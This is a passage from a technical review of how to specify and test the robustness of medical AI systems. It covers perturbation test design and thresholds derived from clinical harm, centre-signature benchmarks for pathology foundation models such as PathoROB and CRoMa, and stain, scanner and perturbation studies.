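A long list of changes is of little use until the team links each one to a possible harm. For example, a patient might misspell a drug's name, so that a pharmacy chatbot mistakes it for another drug and the patient misses a warning about a dangerous interaction. Safety engineers have formal methods of hazard analysis for this, but even one sentence per change helps the team decide what to test first. Xian and colleagues borrow the idea of ranking tests from software engineering. Their definition pairs each cause of degradation with the performance measure that needs protection from it. However, their published examples leave out the harm, and without it a team has no principled way to choose the measure or the threshold.

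### Likely changes and worst cases

The tester then needs altered inputs, and Xian and colleagues contrast two ways of designing them. A threat-based test allows any alteration up to a fixed size and looks for the most damaging one. It considers every altered input x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original and ε is the limit. For images, the distance can be Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. For text, it can be the edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace. A priority-based test uses alterations that the system is likely to meet in practice, such as motion artefacts on an MRI scan or a misspelt diagnosis.

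The distance between two inputs is a poor guide to whether they differ in medical meaning. In a scan of 256 by 256 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 leaves the diagnosis unchanged but moves the image a distance of √(65,536 × 0.1²) = 25.6. Erasing a lesion of five by five pixels that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings moves the image only √(25 × 0.5²) = 2.5. A distance limit large enough to allow the brightening therefore also allows erasing the lesion, which changes the correct answer. Text has the same problem. Two edits turn "hypotension" into "hypertension", while many more are needed to turn "paracetamol" into "acetaminophen", which is the same drug.

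A threat-based test can cover even alterations that nobody thought of, if a mathematical proof shows that no alteration within ε changes the output. A search that finds no damaging alteration is weaker evidence. But ε has to be small for the correct answer to stay the same, which excludes many ordinary scanner differences. Many of the alterations within the limit would also never occur in a hospital. A priority-based test estimates performance under conditions that users will meet, but gives no information about any change missing from the list.

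Xian and colleagues favour priorities because they make better use of limited testing effort, though they accept that the two approaches overlap. Current practice, at least for language models, tends to favour the other approach. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* and judged that only 11 used scenarios a clinician might plausibly produce, while another 3 were mixed. Of the remaining 19, 15 relied on deception, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer was right.

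Chang and colleagues would still keep the worst-case tests because they measure something different, and there are good reasons to agree. Attackers look for the worst case on purpose, and a list of likely changes leaves out those its writers didn't foresee. Few people would have listed "shoulders near the top of the frame" for a COVID-19 detector, yet moving the shoulders there changed the output of the detector that DeGrave and colleagues tested. A useful compromise is to search for the worst case within realistic limits, for example by trying every rotation up to 10 degrees and reporting the most damaging angle as well as the average result.

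An implausible change can still be a useful test. Chang and colleagues class swapping a patient's sex in a case description as implausible, because it corresponds to nothing that happens in a clinic. Xian and colleagues suggest changing such labels to test for differences between groups. The swap isolates the effect of one attribute, much as exchanging the corner markers did in the COVID-19 study, so it is a good test for this purpose as long as the correct answer does not depend on sex.

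### Choosing the measure and the threshold

The choice of measure should depend on the harm to be prevented. For diagnosis, Xian and colleagues recommend measuring the gap in performance between patient groups or the accuracy in the worst-served group. For written reports, they list measures of how closely the wording matches a reference, along with specialised measures that check medical findings and the relations between them. Relying on wording alone is risky because a report that drops the "no" from "no haemorrhage" reverses the finding but still matches the reference almost perfectly.

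The specification needs a minimum score as well as a maximum relative loss of performance. Cheng and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 200 brain MRI images, half of them showing tumours. Weak artefacts reduced accuracy by an average of 3.34% of its original value. A rule that allowed a 5% loss would pass these models, although their average accuracy on the clean images was only 0.645, and guessing would give 0.5. Both limits should apply to each artefact separately, because averaging can hide opposite effects. Cropping the MRI images raised one model's accuracy by 13.3%, probably by removing empty background, while noise on chest X-rays reduced another's by 38.5%.

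The minimum score can come from the harm the hospital is willing to accept. Suppose an assistant drafts MRI reports and a radiologist checks them against the images. If the assistant omits a share m of urgent findings and the radiologist catches a share c of those omissions, the share that both miss is

m × (1 − c)

If the hospital will accept 5 missed findings per 1,000 and the radiologist catches 90% of omissions, m can be as high as 5%. If the radiologist has come to trust the drafts and catches only half, m must be no more than 1%. The threshold for the model therefore depends on the share of omissions the radiologist catches, which someone has to measure or at least estimate cautiously.

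The number of test cases matters too. Suppose the assistant must report at least 95% of urgent findings. A score of 19 out of 20 is weak evidence that it does, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. For 190 out of 200, the interval is 91% to 97%. If the lower end must pass 95%, the assistant needs about 197 out of 200. A model that truly finds 98% would fall short of that score more than half the time, so a developer with a good model has a reason to pay for more cases.

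Finally, the specification should say when to decline to answer. It should limit both how often the system answers when an image is unreadable and how often it declines when an image is readable. Without the second limit, a system could meet the first by refusing everything. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper also treats excessive refusal as a failure. Refusals should also be counted separately from wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues scored each refusal as an error, and GPT-4o's accuracy on brain MRI rose by 8.9% after they added uneven brightness. They suspect that the model simply refused fewer questions.

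### An MRI report assistant

One of Xian and colleagues' two worked examples is the pharmacy chatbot; the other is an assistant that writes reports from MRI scans. They list ten scenarios for the assistant:

- conversations of up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images
- scanners from the top four vendors
- differences in acquisition mode, contrast, cropping and resolution
- common artefacts, with refusal allowed if quality is too low
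- the major organs and body sections, with refusal allowed if an image does not resemble human anatomy
- specialised vocabulary
- spatial relations in the anatomy
- the order in which signs of disease appear over time
- paraphrases and typing errors
- off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans

The list sets some specific limits, such as the number of turns, but no thresholds for passing. The table gives tests for three of the scenarios. **The test designs and thresholds are illustrative**; a real team would derive its own from the harm, as described above.

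| Scenario | Possible harm | Test | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scanner vendors | Reports omit a bleed or tumour on one vendor's scans | 200 scans with an urgent finding from each vendor | For every vendor, reports mention at least 197 of 200 findings |
| Common artefacts | An unreadable scan gets a confident "normal" | 200 scans with an urgent finding, each in a clean, a slightly degraded and an unreadable version | Clean: at least 197 findings reported. Slightly degraded: at most 4 fewer, counting refusals as misses. Unreadable: at least 190 refusals |
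| Order of events | A report calls a growing tumour a shrinking one, and the patient stays on a failing drug | 200 pairs of dated scans showing growth or shrinkage, uploaded in both orders | Correct direction in both orders for at least 197 pairs |

The vendor test would reveal a weakness but might not explain it, because hospitals that buy different scanners also treat different patients, as the comparison of Duke and Emory showed. Scanning the same people on several machines would isolate the scanner's effect, but few teams could do that for 200 urgent cases.

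The hard part of the artefact test is deciding what counts as slightly degraded. Cheng and colleagues used preset software settings for weak and strong artefacts and acknowledge that they had no measured boundary between the two. A panel of radiologists could set that boundary by marking each altered scan as readable or not. The models Cheng and colleagues tested flagged an average of only 19.4% of brain MRI images with strong artefacts, far below the refusal threshold. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Testers can take some of their alterations from *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which offers 40 types, 28 of them specific to medical images.

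The third test compares the model's answers when the same scans are uploaded in two different orders. The model should reach the same conclusion about whether the tumour grew, because the dates on the scans show which is newer. A model that assumes the last image uploaded is the newest will get one of the two orders wrong.

### When the user is a researcher

A research tool can use the same kind of encoder, but its errors have different consequences. Suppose a model ranks genes for a laboratory to study, and the laboratory tests the top 20. If 12 normally prove to be real effects, the laboratory needs about 1.7 experiments per real finding. If a new batch of cells reduces the number of real effects to 6, it needs about 3.3. The immediate harm is wasted work, but if the researchers publish the ranking without checking it in the laboratory, others may build on a false finding.

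The requirement should therefore set a minimum share of top-ranked results that must be real effects, based on what an experiment costs. For example, it could require that at least 10 of the top 20 genes be real effects in every new batch for which the answers are already known. Requiring only that the ranking stay the same between batches would be a mistake, because a model can pick the same wrong genes every time.

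The foreseeable changes also differ. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports 2,128 experiments on 11 models, most of which were vulnerable to realistic experimental errors and to routine choices in data processing. Some of the damaging errors were too subtle for current measurement tools to detect. A rule that the model should decline poor-quality data offers little protection against such errors, so the specification has to rely on repeated experiments instead. The models for cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstruct molecules from images of frozen samples, were surprisingly robust even in the worst case.

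Some research uses need very little of this. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting guidelines for language models in health economics, accepts that robustness checks may be less relevant when a script fixes every input and prompt, as long as the researchers explain the omission. This exemption rarely applies to clinical systems, because their inputs come from patients and busy staff. It also doesn't carry over when a research tool is put to a new use. If a gene ranking is later used to decide which patients may enter a drug trial, it can deny someone treatment, so it needs a new specification before that use begins.

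## Testing whether the representation encodes the disease or the hospital

A specification for a pathology tool will usually require it to work at a different hospital. A team can test part of this requirement before building the tool, because the frozen encoder already exists. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a centre signature, the technical traces that reveal which hospital a slide came from. The test measures how strongly the encoder's output reflects this signature and how strongly it reflects the disease.

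### Building a balanced set

The tester first collects tiles from at least two hospitals, with the same number for every combination of hospital and diagnosis. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues did this for the PathoROB benchmark in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, June 2026). The benchmark's simplest part, Camelyon, contains 20,400 lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals.

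| | Radboud (Nijmegen) | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5,100 tiles | 5,100 tiles |
| Normal | 5,100 tiles | 5,100 tiles |

A classifier given only the hospital would diagnose half of these tiles correctly, no better than guessing. In the earlier pneumonia example, such a classifier would have been right 90% of the time.

Existing archives are rarely balanced. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, has tissue from more than 140 institutions. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. The code therefore identifies the cancer type. For PathoROB, the researchers drew 94 small sets from TCGA, each with two cancer types, two centres and 300 tiles per combination of cancer type and centre.

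The encoder then turns every tile into an embedding, and the tester fits two probes, one for the diagnosis and one for the hospital. These can be linear probes or k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each tile the most common label among the k tiles with the most similar embeddings. The usual distance between two embeddings is

d(i, j) = 1 − cos(z_i, z_j)

This distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it grows with the angle between them. The tester ignores neighbours from the tile's own slide because they share its tissue, stain and scan, so they would be close whatever the encoder had learned.

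### How well the hospital can be predicted

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on 2,000 tiles from five centres and five cancer types. Linear probes identified the centre for 93% to 99% of the tiles, depending on the encoder, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since some tiles show too little tissue to reveal the cancer type.

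PathoROB is a broader benchmark, with about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes, 34 medical centres and 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped to develop it, the published study found that probes could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, ran nearest-neighbour probes for 20 encoders on Camelyon. Balanced accuracy for the hospital was 91% to 100%, and it was still 91% to 96% for the six encoders that were most robust on the paper's own measure. On the same tiles, probes for tumour versus normal reached 93% to 99%. Every encoder therefore contains both kinds of information, and a rule that rejected any encoder with a recognisable centre signature would reject them all.

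Signatures also exist within a single hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, all from Radboud. Probes trained on the encoders' embeddings identified which slide a tile came from for 81% to 90% of tiles, against 11% by guessing. Other probes identified the tile's Gleason pattern, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a man has treatment or only monitoring. These probes were right for 72% to 80% of tiles when the training examples came from the same slide, but for only 47% to 60% when they came from the other eight. A tester who splits tiles at random, so that each slide appears in both training and test data, would report the higher figures for Gleason pattern.

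Slide identity stayed easy to predict after the researchers removed all colour from the images, so the signature must also lie in texture, compression or structure. Some of the signature probably reflects real biological differences, because each slide came from a different patient.

The encoder with the strongest slide signature, HistoEncoder, also had the best accuracy on new slides, at 59.7%. The comparison is confounded because HistoEncoder received larger tiles than the others and its developers had trained it specifically on prostate tissue. It also involves only nine slides. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the strength of a signature as a measure of harm. An encoder can carry a strong signature and an even stronger disease signal, so a better test would measure which has more influence when they conflict.

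### The robustness index

PathoROB's robustness index is computed from each tile's nearest neighbours. A neighbour can share the tile's disease, its hospital, both or neither. Only neighbours that share exactly one help distinguish whether the representation encodes the disease or the hospital.

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class** | SS: ignored | SO: evidence for disease |
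| **Other class** | OS: evidence for hospital | OO: ignored |

An SS neighbour might be close because of the disease, the hospital or both, and an OO neighbour shares neither. The index adds up the SO and OS neighbours of all the tiles and takes

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose a tester examines the 11 nearest neighbours of each of 20 tiles, or 220 neighbours in all. Of these, 165 share both the tile's disease and its hospital (SS), 5 share neither (OO), 30 share only the disease (SO) and 20 share only the hospital (OS). Then RI = 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.60, meaning that 60% of the neighbours that share only one property share the disease. A score of 1 means that all such neighbours share the disease, and a score of 0 means that they all share the hospital.

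The number of neighbours, k, affects the result. PathoROB finds the k at which each encoder's embeddings best predict the diagnosis, then uses the median of these values as the shared k for all encoders. Its software uses 11 neighbours on Camelyon and 61 on the paired TCGA sets.

An encoder with no useful information scores 0.5 on a two-by-two set, but not on every balanced set. Grisi and colleagues also built a set of prostate biopsies with six grades, two hospitals and 250 slides in each combination. Each slide has 250 possible SO neighbours and 1,250 OS neighbours, so random embeddings would score about 250 / 1,500, or 0.17. The researchers avoided this by scoring the grades two at a time. A team that builds its own test set should do the same, or at least calculate the chance score before interpreting a low score.

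Readers also have to check which index a paper uses. De Jong and colleagues' original index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. On their data it could range from about 1/4 to 4, where 1 means the two counts are equal. Virchow scored 0.93, so the centre had slightly more influence than the cancer type, but 0.93 would be an excellent score on PathoROB's index. Only Virchow's successor, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. The older ratio is still used, for example in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), which counts 25 neighbours instead of 50.

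### What PathoROB found

All 20 encoders in the PathoROB study had robustness deficits. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in the 2025 preprint. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) later ran the benchmark's official software on ten unmodified encoders and published the scores for each part of the benchmark. The table shows six of the ten. The tiles in the last column come from oesophageal tissue.

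| Encoder | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

The averages obscure large differences between the parts. UNI2-h scores above 0.8 on two parts, but its score on Camelyon is close to a tie between disease and hospital. Phikon-v2 scores 0.019 on Camelyon, which means that when a neighbour shared only one of these properties with the tile, that property was the hospital 98% of the time.

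The scanner may explain much of Camelyon's difficulty. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings for five Dutch centres, three of which used the same model of scanner. Tiles from those three formed a single cloud, while tiles from each of the other two, which used different scanners, formed a separate cloud. If this is typical, testing an encoder only on hospitals that use the same model of scanner would make it look more robust than it is. Replacing a hospital's scanner could also move its tiles to a different region of the representation, even if its patients and staining stayed the same.

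To find out whether centre signatures lead to wrong diagnoses, testers following the PathoROB protocol train linear probes on a series of sets in which the hospital predicts the diagnosis more and more strongly. The number of tiles from each class and each hospital stays the same, but the combinations change. The strength of the association, measured by Cramér's V, ranges from 0, where the diagnoses are evenly spread across the hospitals, to 1, where one hospital supplies all the tumour tiles and the other all the normal ones. A split of 90% and 10%, as in the pneumonia example, has a V of 0.8. The testers then measure each probe's accuracy on a balanced set. BIFOLD describes a case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

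**Training scale.** Larger encoders trained on more diverse data did better, as did those trained on images together with text. In the preprint, Ebbert and Della Corte report a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. There are many exceptions, so the size of the training set can't replace the test. Phikon-v2's developers used about ten times as many tiles as they had for the original Phikon, yet the two had almost the same average in Filiot and colleagues' tests, 0.469 and 0.476. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon, Hibou-L scored 0.013 after training on more than a million slides, while CONCH scored 0.662 after training on about 21,000 slides and on captions. The captions may partly explain the difference, because captions usually describe tissue and seldom mention the scanner.

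The PathoROB team also tried to repair the representations without retraining the encoders. Stain normalisation shifts each image's colours towards a reference before encoding, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings afterwards so that those from different hospitals overlap. These methods considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte report that combining the two did not eliminate it either.

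Batch correction can fall short when the proportion of tumours differs between hospitals. Suppose one entry in the embedding is 2 units higher for tumours, and the scanner at hospital A adds 3 units to every tile. A simple form of batch correction subtracts each hospital's average. If half of each hospital's tiles are tumours, tumours end up at +1 and normal tiles at −1 in both hospitals, so the correction removes the scanner's effect and keeps the full difference between tumour and normal tiles. If 90% of A's tiles and 10% of B's are tumours, the averages are 4.8 and 0.2. A's tumours end up at 0.2 and B's normal tiles at −0.2, so the correction has shrunk the real difference between these two groups from 2 units to 0.4. A correction that works on a balanced benchmark can therefore remove real differences from the unbalanced data it is needed for.

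Other groups have retrained encoders to raise their scores on this index. If developers also use the index to decide when to stop training, the improvement will look larger than it is. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* acknowledges this about its own results.

### Tiles that the index leaves out

A tile affects the robustness index only if at least one of its k nearest neighbours is an SO or OS tile. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles met this condition, depending on the encoder. For most tiles, all 11 nearest neighbours were of the same class and from the same hospital. The nearest SO or OS tile was typically about the 149th neighbour.

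Two encoders' scores can therefore be based on different tiles. In these tests, UNI2-h's index of 0.515 was calculated from 13% of the tiles, and CONCHv1.5's index of 0.774 from 46%. The problem is largely confined to Camelyon. Between 67% and 100% of the oesophageal tiles contributed, as did at least 99% of the tiles in a TCGA set with four cancer types and four centres.

Grisi and colleagues have two further objections. The index ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it gives a single number for the whole set, so nobody can look up which tiles are at risk. Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every tile its own score. It searches outwards from tile i until it has found the five nearest SO tiles and the five nearest OS tiles, however distant they are. If d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to these two groups, then

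CRoMa(i) = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the five SO tiles are at an average distance of 0.20 and the five OS tiles at 0.30, the score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.20. A positive score means that the same disease at another hospital is closer than a different diagnosis at the same hospital, and a negative score means the reverse. Doubling all the distances leaves the score unchanged, so an encoder does not score higher just because its embeddings are more widely spread.

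The table gives Camelyon results for six of the 20 encoders. The last column is the average score of the worst tenth of the tiles.

| Encoder | Hospital predicted | RI | Tiles counted in RI | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below 0 | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.7% | 0.478 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
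| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% | −0.21 |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.108 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

The medians for the 20 encoders ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 were positive. A median of −0.44 means that the nearest tiles with the wrong diagnosis from the same hospital are about 2.6 times closer than the nearest tiles with the right diagnosis from the other hospital.

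Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median score, but CONCH has almost twice as many tiles at or below zero. Every encoder had some tiles for which the hospital outweighed the disease, and the average score of the worst tenth was negative for all 20 encoders on all three tile sets. A hospital needs to know which patients those tiles come from. If they are spread at random over a slide, a tool that combines thousands of tiles may still work, but if they are concentrated in one rare tumour type, the average score will not reveal the problem. Grisi and colleagues suggest using the scores to search for such groups, but they have not yet shown that this works for an individual model.

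CRoMa adds little for ranking encoders. On Camelyon, its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the robustness index's ranking, where 1 means identical order. The plain hospital probe does about as well. Encoders from which it predicted the hospital more accurately had a lower median CRoMa, with a correlation of −0.94. A team that only wants to choose between encoders could run the probe, which takes a few lines of code. CRoMa's advantage is that it scores each tile.

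The tester should report diagnostic accuracy next to any robustness score, because an encoder can score well without being useful. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, as a control. Its robustness index on Camelyon was 0.561, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. But on the TCGA set with four cancer types, its embeddings gave the right type for only 61% of tiles, compared with 88% for the best pathology encoder.

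Overlap with the training data can also inflate an encoder's score. Midnight-12k was trained only on TCGA and had the highest CRoMa on the TCGA tiles, 0.40 against 0.16 for the next-best encoder. When the researchers compared TCGA and other cases within the oesophageal collection, Midnight-12k gained more from the TCGA cases than any other encoder did. It still led without them, so the overlap had increased its lead but did not account for all of it.

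A good result for one diagnosis does not always carry over to another. Grisi and colleagues also tested four encoders that represent whole slides. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, labelled as benign or cancer, one of them, PRISM, had a positive median CRoMa. On the larger set with six grades, all four medians were negative. The two sets differ in other ways, so the finer labels may not be the only cause, but the result is a good reason to run the test with the classes the tool will have to tell apart.

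### From a low score to a wrong diagnosis

Grisi and colleagues tested whether these scores predict errors by repeating PathoROB's experiment, in which the hospital becomes increasingly informative about the class label. They measured the share of each probe's above-chance performance that was lost, which is a fairer comparison than the percentage lost from raw accuracy. In a two-class task, falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and from 0.95 to 0.79 both reduce raw accuracy by about 17%, but the first removes all of the probe's above-chance performance and the second removes only about a third.

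The table gives the Spearman correlations between each score and the performance that the probes retained, across the 20 encoders.

| Test tiles | Score | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals used in training | CRoMa | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| | RI | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| New hospitals | CRoMa | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| | RI | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

These correlations are strong, and the older index does about as well as its replacement even though it leaves out some tiles. The correlations are weaker for new hospitals, where stains and scanners also differ from those in the probe's training data. The researchers put the shortcut into the training data themselves, so the correlations show which encoders are most affected when a shortcut exists, but not how many wrong diagnoses a finished tool would make in a hospital where the shortcut might be weak or absent.

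As in the pneumonia example, a signature does harm mainly when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose one entry in the embedding is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B, and the other entries encode the disease. In a balanced training set, the hospital entry does not help predict the diagnosis, so a linear probe gives it a weight close to zero. If 90% of A's tiles and 10% of B's are tumours, the best weight with the same encoder is ln 9, or about 2.2. Moving the same tissue from A to B then lowers the log-odds of a tumour by 4.4, which divides the odds by 81.

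Hospitals really do produce different images, so one could argue that a good encoder should represent the differences and that whoever builds the diagnostic tool can ignore them. De Jong and colleagues consider this argument but doubt that the differences can be ignored in practice. The entries that encode the hospital are probably not cleanly separate from those that encode the disease, and because hospitals treat different patients, hospital and disease are almost always somewhat correlated. De Jong and colleagues also found that logistic regression more often misclassified the tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital, although logistic regression can in principle give the hospital no weight.

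A signature can also do harm in balanced data if the tool relies directly on distances between embeddings. De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of nearest-neighbour classifiers on breast and colon cancer, each of which had tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would have come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. Image search has the same weakness. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) warns that a pathologist who looks up similar past cases may get slides with a similar stain instead of similar tissue.

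A low robustness score is therefore a good reason to prefer another encoder, especially for image search or when the training data come from hospitals with very different patients. A high score is weaker evidence, because these tests cover only labelled differences. If the labels record the hospital but not the staining batch, the tests will miss batch signatures within a hospital.

Before these tests, a developer can count each hospital's diagnoses in the tool's own training data. If one hospital supplied most of the cancers, even Virchow2 needs checking, because a probe can still identify the hospital from Virchow2's embeddings for about 96% of Camelyon tiles.

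## Testing the outputs on altered and external data

A robustness score for an encoder cannot replace a test of the finished tool, because the component on top of the encoder can hide the encoder's weaknesses or make them worse. A thorough evaluation tests the tool on both altered inputs and data from other hospitals. Altering one property of the inputs in measured steps shows what caused any loss of performance. Testing on data from other hospitals is closer to real use, but so many things differ at once that the cause of a failure is often unclear.

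### Changing only the stain

Most slides carry two dyes, haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours the rest pink. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, change the stain in software and leave the tissue's structure alone. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Choose target stains from a library. Theirs covers 11 staining recipes and seven scanners.
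2. Measure the colour and strength of the stain on each test slide.
3. Replace each slide's stain with the target stain and run the model.

The software works with optical density, a measure of how much light the tissue absorbs:

OD = −log(I / I₀) ≈ i_H · s_H + i_E · s_E + a small remainder

Here I is the brightness of a pixel and I₀ is its brightness with no tissue in the way. Each s is the colour of a dye and each i is the amount of that dye. If a given amount of dye lets half the light through, twice as much lets a quarter through. Scaling i_H and i_E therefore makes the stain stronger or weaker, and replacing s_H and s_E changes its colours.

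Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect treatment, on slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer. They ran each model on the original slides and four altered versions: weak stain, strong stain, dyes of similar colour and dyes of distinct colour. AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The gap between a model's best and worst AUC across the five versions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with higher AUCs tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation between AUC and gap was weak (−0.28). Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Of these, the seven that used the encoder UNI2-h had gaps of 0.009 to 0.013 and the other three had gaps of 0.020 to 0.024, a difference that a hospital could not have seen from AUC alone.

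The models that used UNI2-h were also more stable than those that used Virchow2, although Virchow2 has the higher robustness index on PathoROB. This is a good reason to test the whole tool. The protocol leaves out section thickness, focus and image compression. It also measures only AUC, so a model whose probabilities all drifted upwards would still pass.

### The same tumours in 30 laboratories

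Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, varied the stain physically. They studied 14 types of tumour, including sarcomas (cancers of connective tissue) and tumours that resemble them. For each type, they cut thin neighbouring sections from one block of tissue, sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining, and scanned the stained sections on three machines. The colours grouped mostly by scanner, not by laboratory.

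That collection has only one tumour of each type, so it is of little use for judging accuracy across patients. To measure the scanner's effect on diagnosis, the researchers took eight cases of each type, all stained by one hospital, and scanned the same slides on all three scanners. They trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested them all on images from one of the scanners. Classifiers that used the encoders UNI-v2 and TITAN did well whichever scanner had supplied the training images. With CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM, accuracy dropped noticeably when the training and test scanners differed.

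A last test used 813 ordinary clinical slides with stains from 74 institutions. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 tumour types.

| Encoder | Slides from the home laboratory | Slides from 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Virchow | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| ResNet50, an older network without pathology pre-training | 0.82 | 0.47 |

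Both sets came from the same model of scanner, so the scanner does not explain the drops in performance. The stain may not explain all of the drops either, because the patients also differed. Adding 121 outside slides to the training data recovered much of the lost performance for several encoders.

### Plotting performance against strength

A single altered version of each image shows whether a model copes with that version. A series of increasing strengths also shows where it starts to fail. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, did this for twelve pathology encoders, with a linear probe on each, using 11 kinds of alteration on four datasets. At each strength their software searches for the most damaging alteration within the limit. They then average the AUC over L evenly spaced strengths:

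PPI = (1/L) × (AUC₁ + AUC₂ + … + AUC_L)

A model with AUCs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.45 at five increasing perturbation strengths has a Perturbation Performance Index (PPI) of 0.75, and so does a model that scores 0.75 at every strength. The first model would be much better for a hospital whose images are only slightly degraded, so a report should include the curve of AUC against strength as well as the index.

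The encoders were most robust to blur, rotation and cropping, with PPIs of about 0.8 to 1.0. The PPI fell to 0.6–0.75 with stain changes and to 0.4–0.6 with noise, brightness changes and compression. A PPI below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which is possible because the software searches for alterations that mislead the model.

Robustness improved modestly from small to medium encoders and levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters. Encoders with more than a billion parameters were no more robust and sometimes less so. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of size because the twelve encoders also differ in training data and design, but it gives buyers no reason to pay for the largest encoder for the sake of robustness.

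MedFM-Robust, the collection of 40 alterations, extends this kind of test to eight types of medical image. Some alterations, such as noise and rotation, apply to any picture. Others imitate faults specific to one type of image, such as metal streaks on CT or bubbles in endoscopy. Cui and colleagues set five levels of severity using structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images. The software strengthens each alteration until the similarity falls into a band, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Alterations at the same level therefore change the picture to a similar degree, but they may not be equally serious medically, because a small smudge over a lesion can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

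The tests covered two general-purpose vision-language models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini, and three medical ones, MedGemma, its successor MedGemma-1.5 and LLaVA-Med. They also covered SAM-Med2D and MedSAM, which outline structures in images. When answering questions about clean images, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy, 67%, but its accuracy fell by 36 percentage points on altered images. GPT-4o-mini fell by only about 6 points from 50%, so it was more accurate than Gemini-2.5-flash on altered images. MedGemma's accuracy fell by only about 3 points.

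The effect of altering the images also depended on the task. When the models had to mark the location of a structure, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on altered ones, and MedGemma-1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. BLEU scores for image captions hardly changed, but BLEU measures only overlap in wording, so it can miss a reversed finding.

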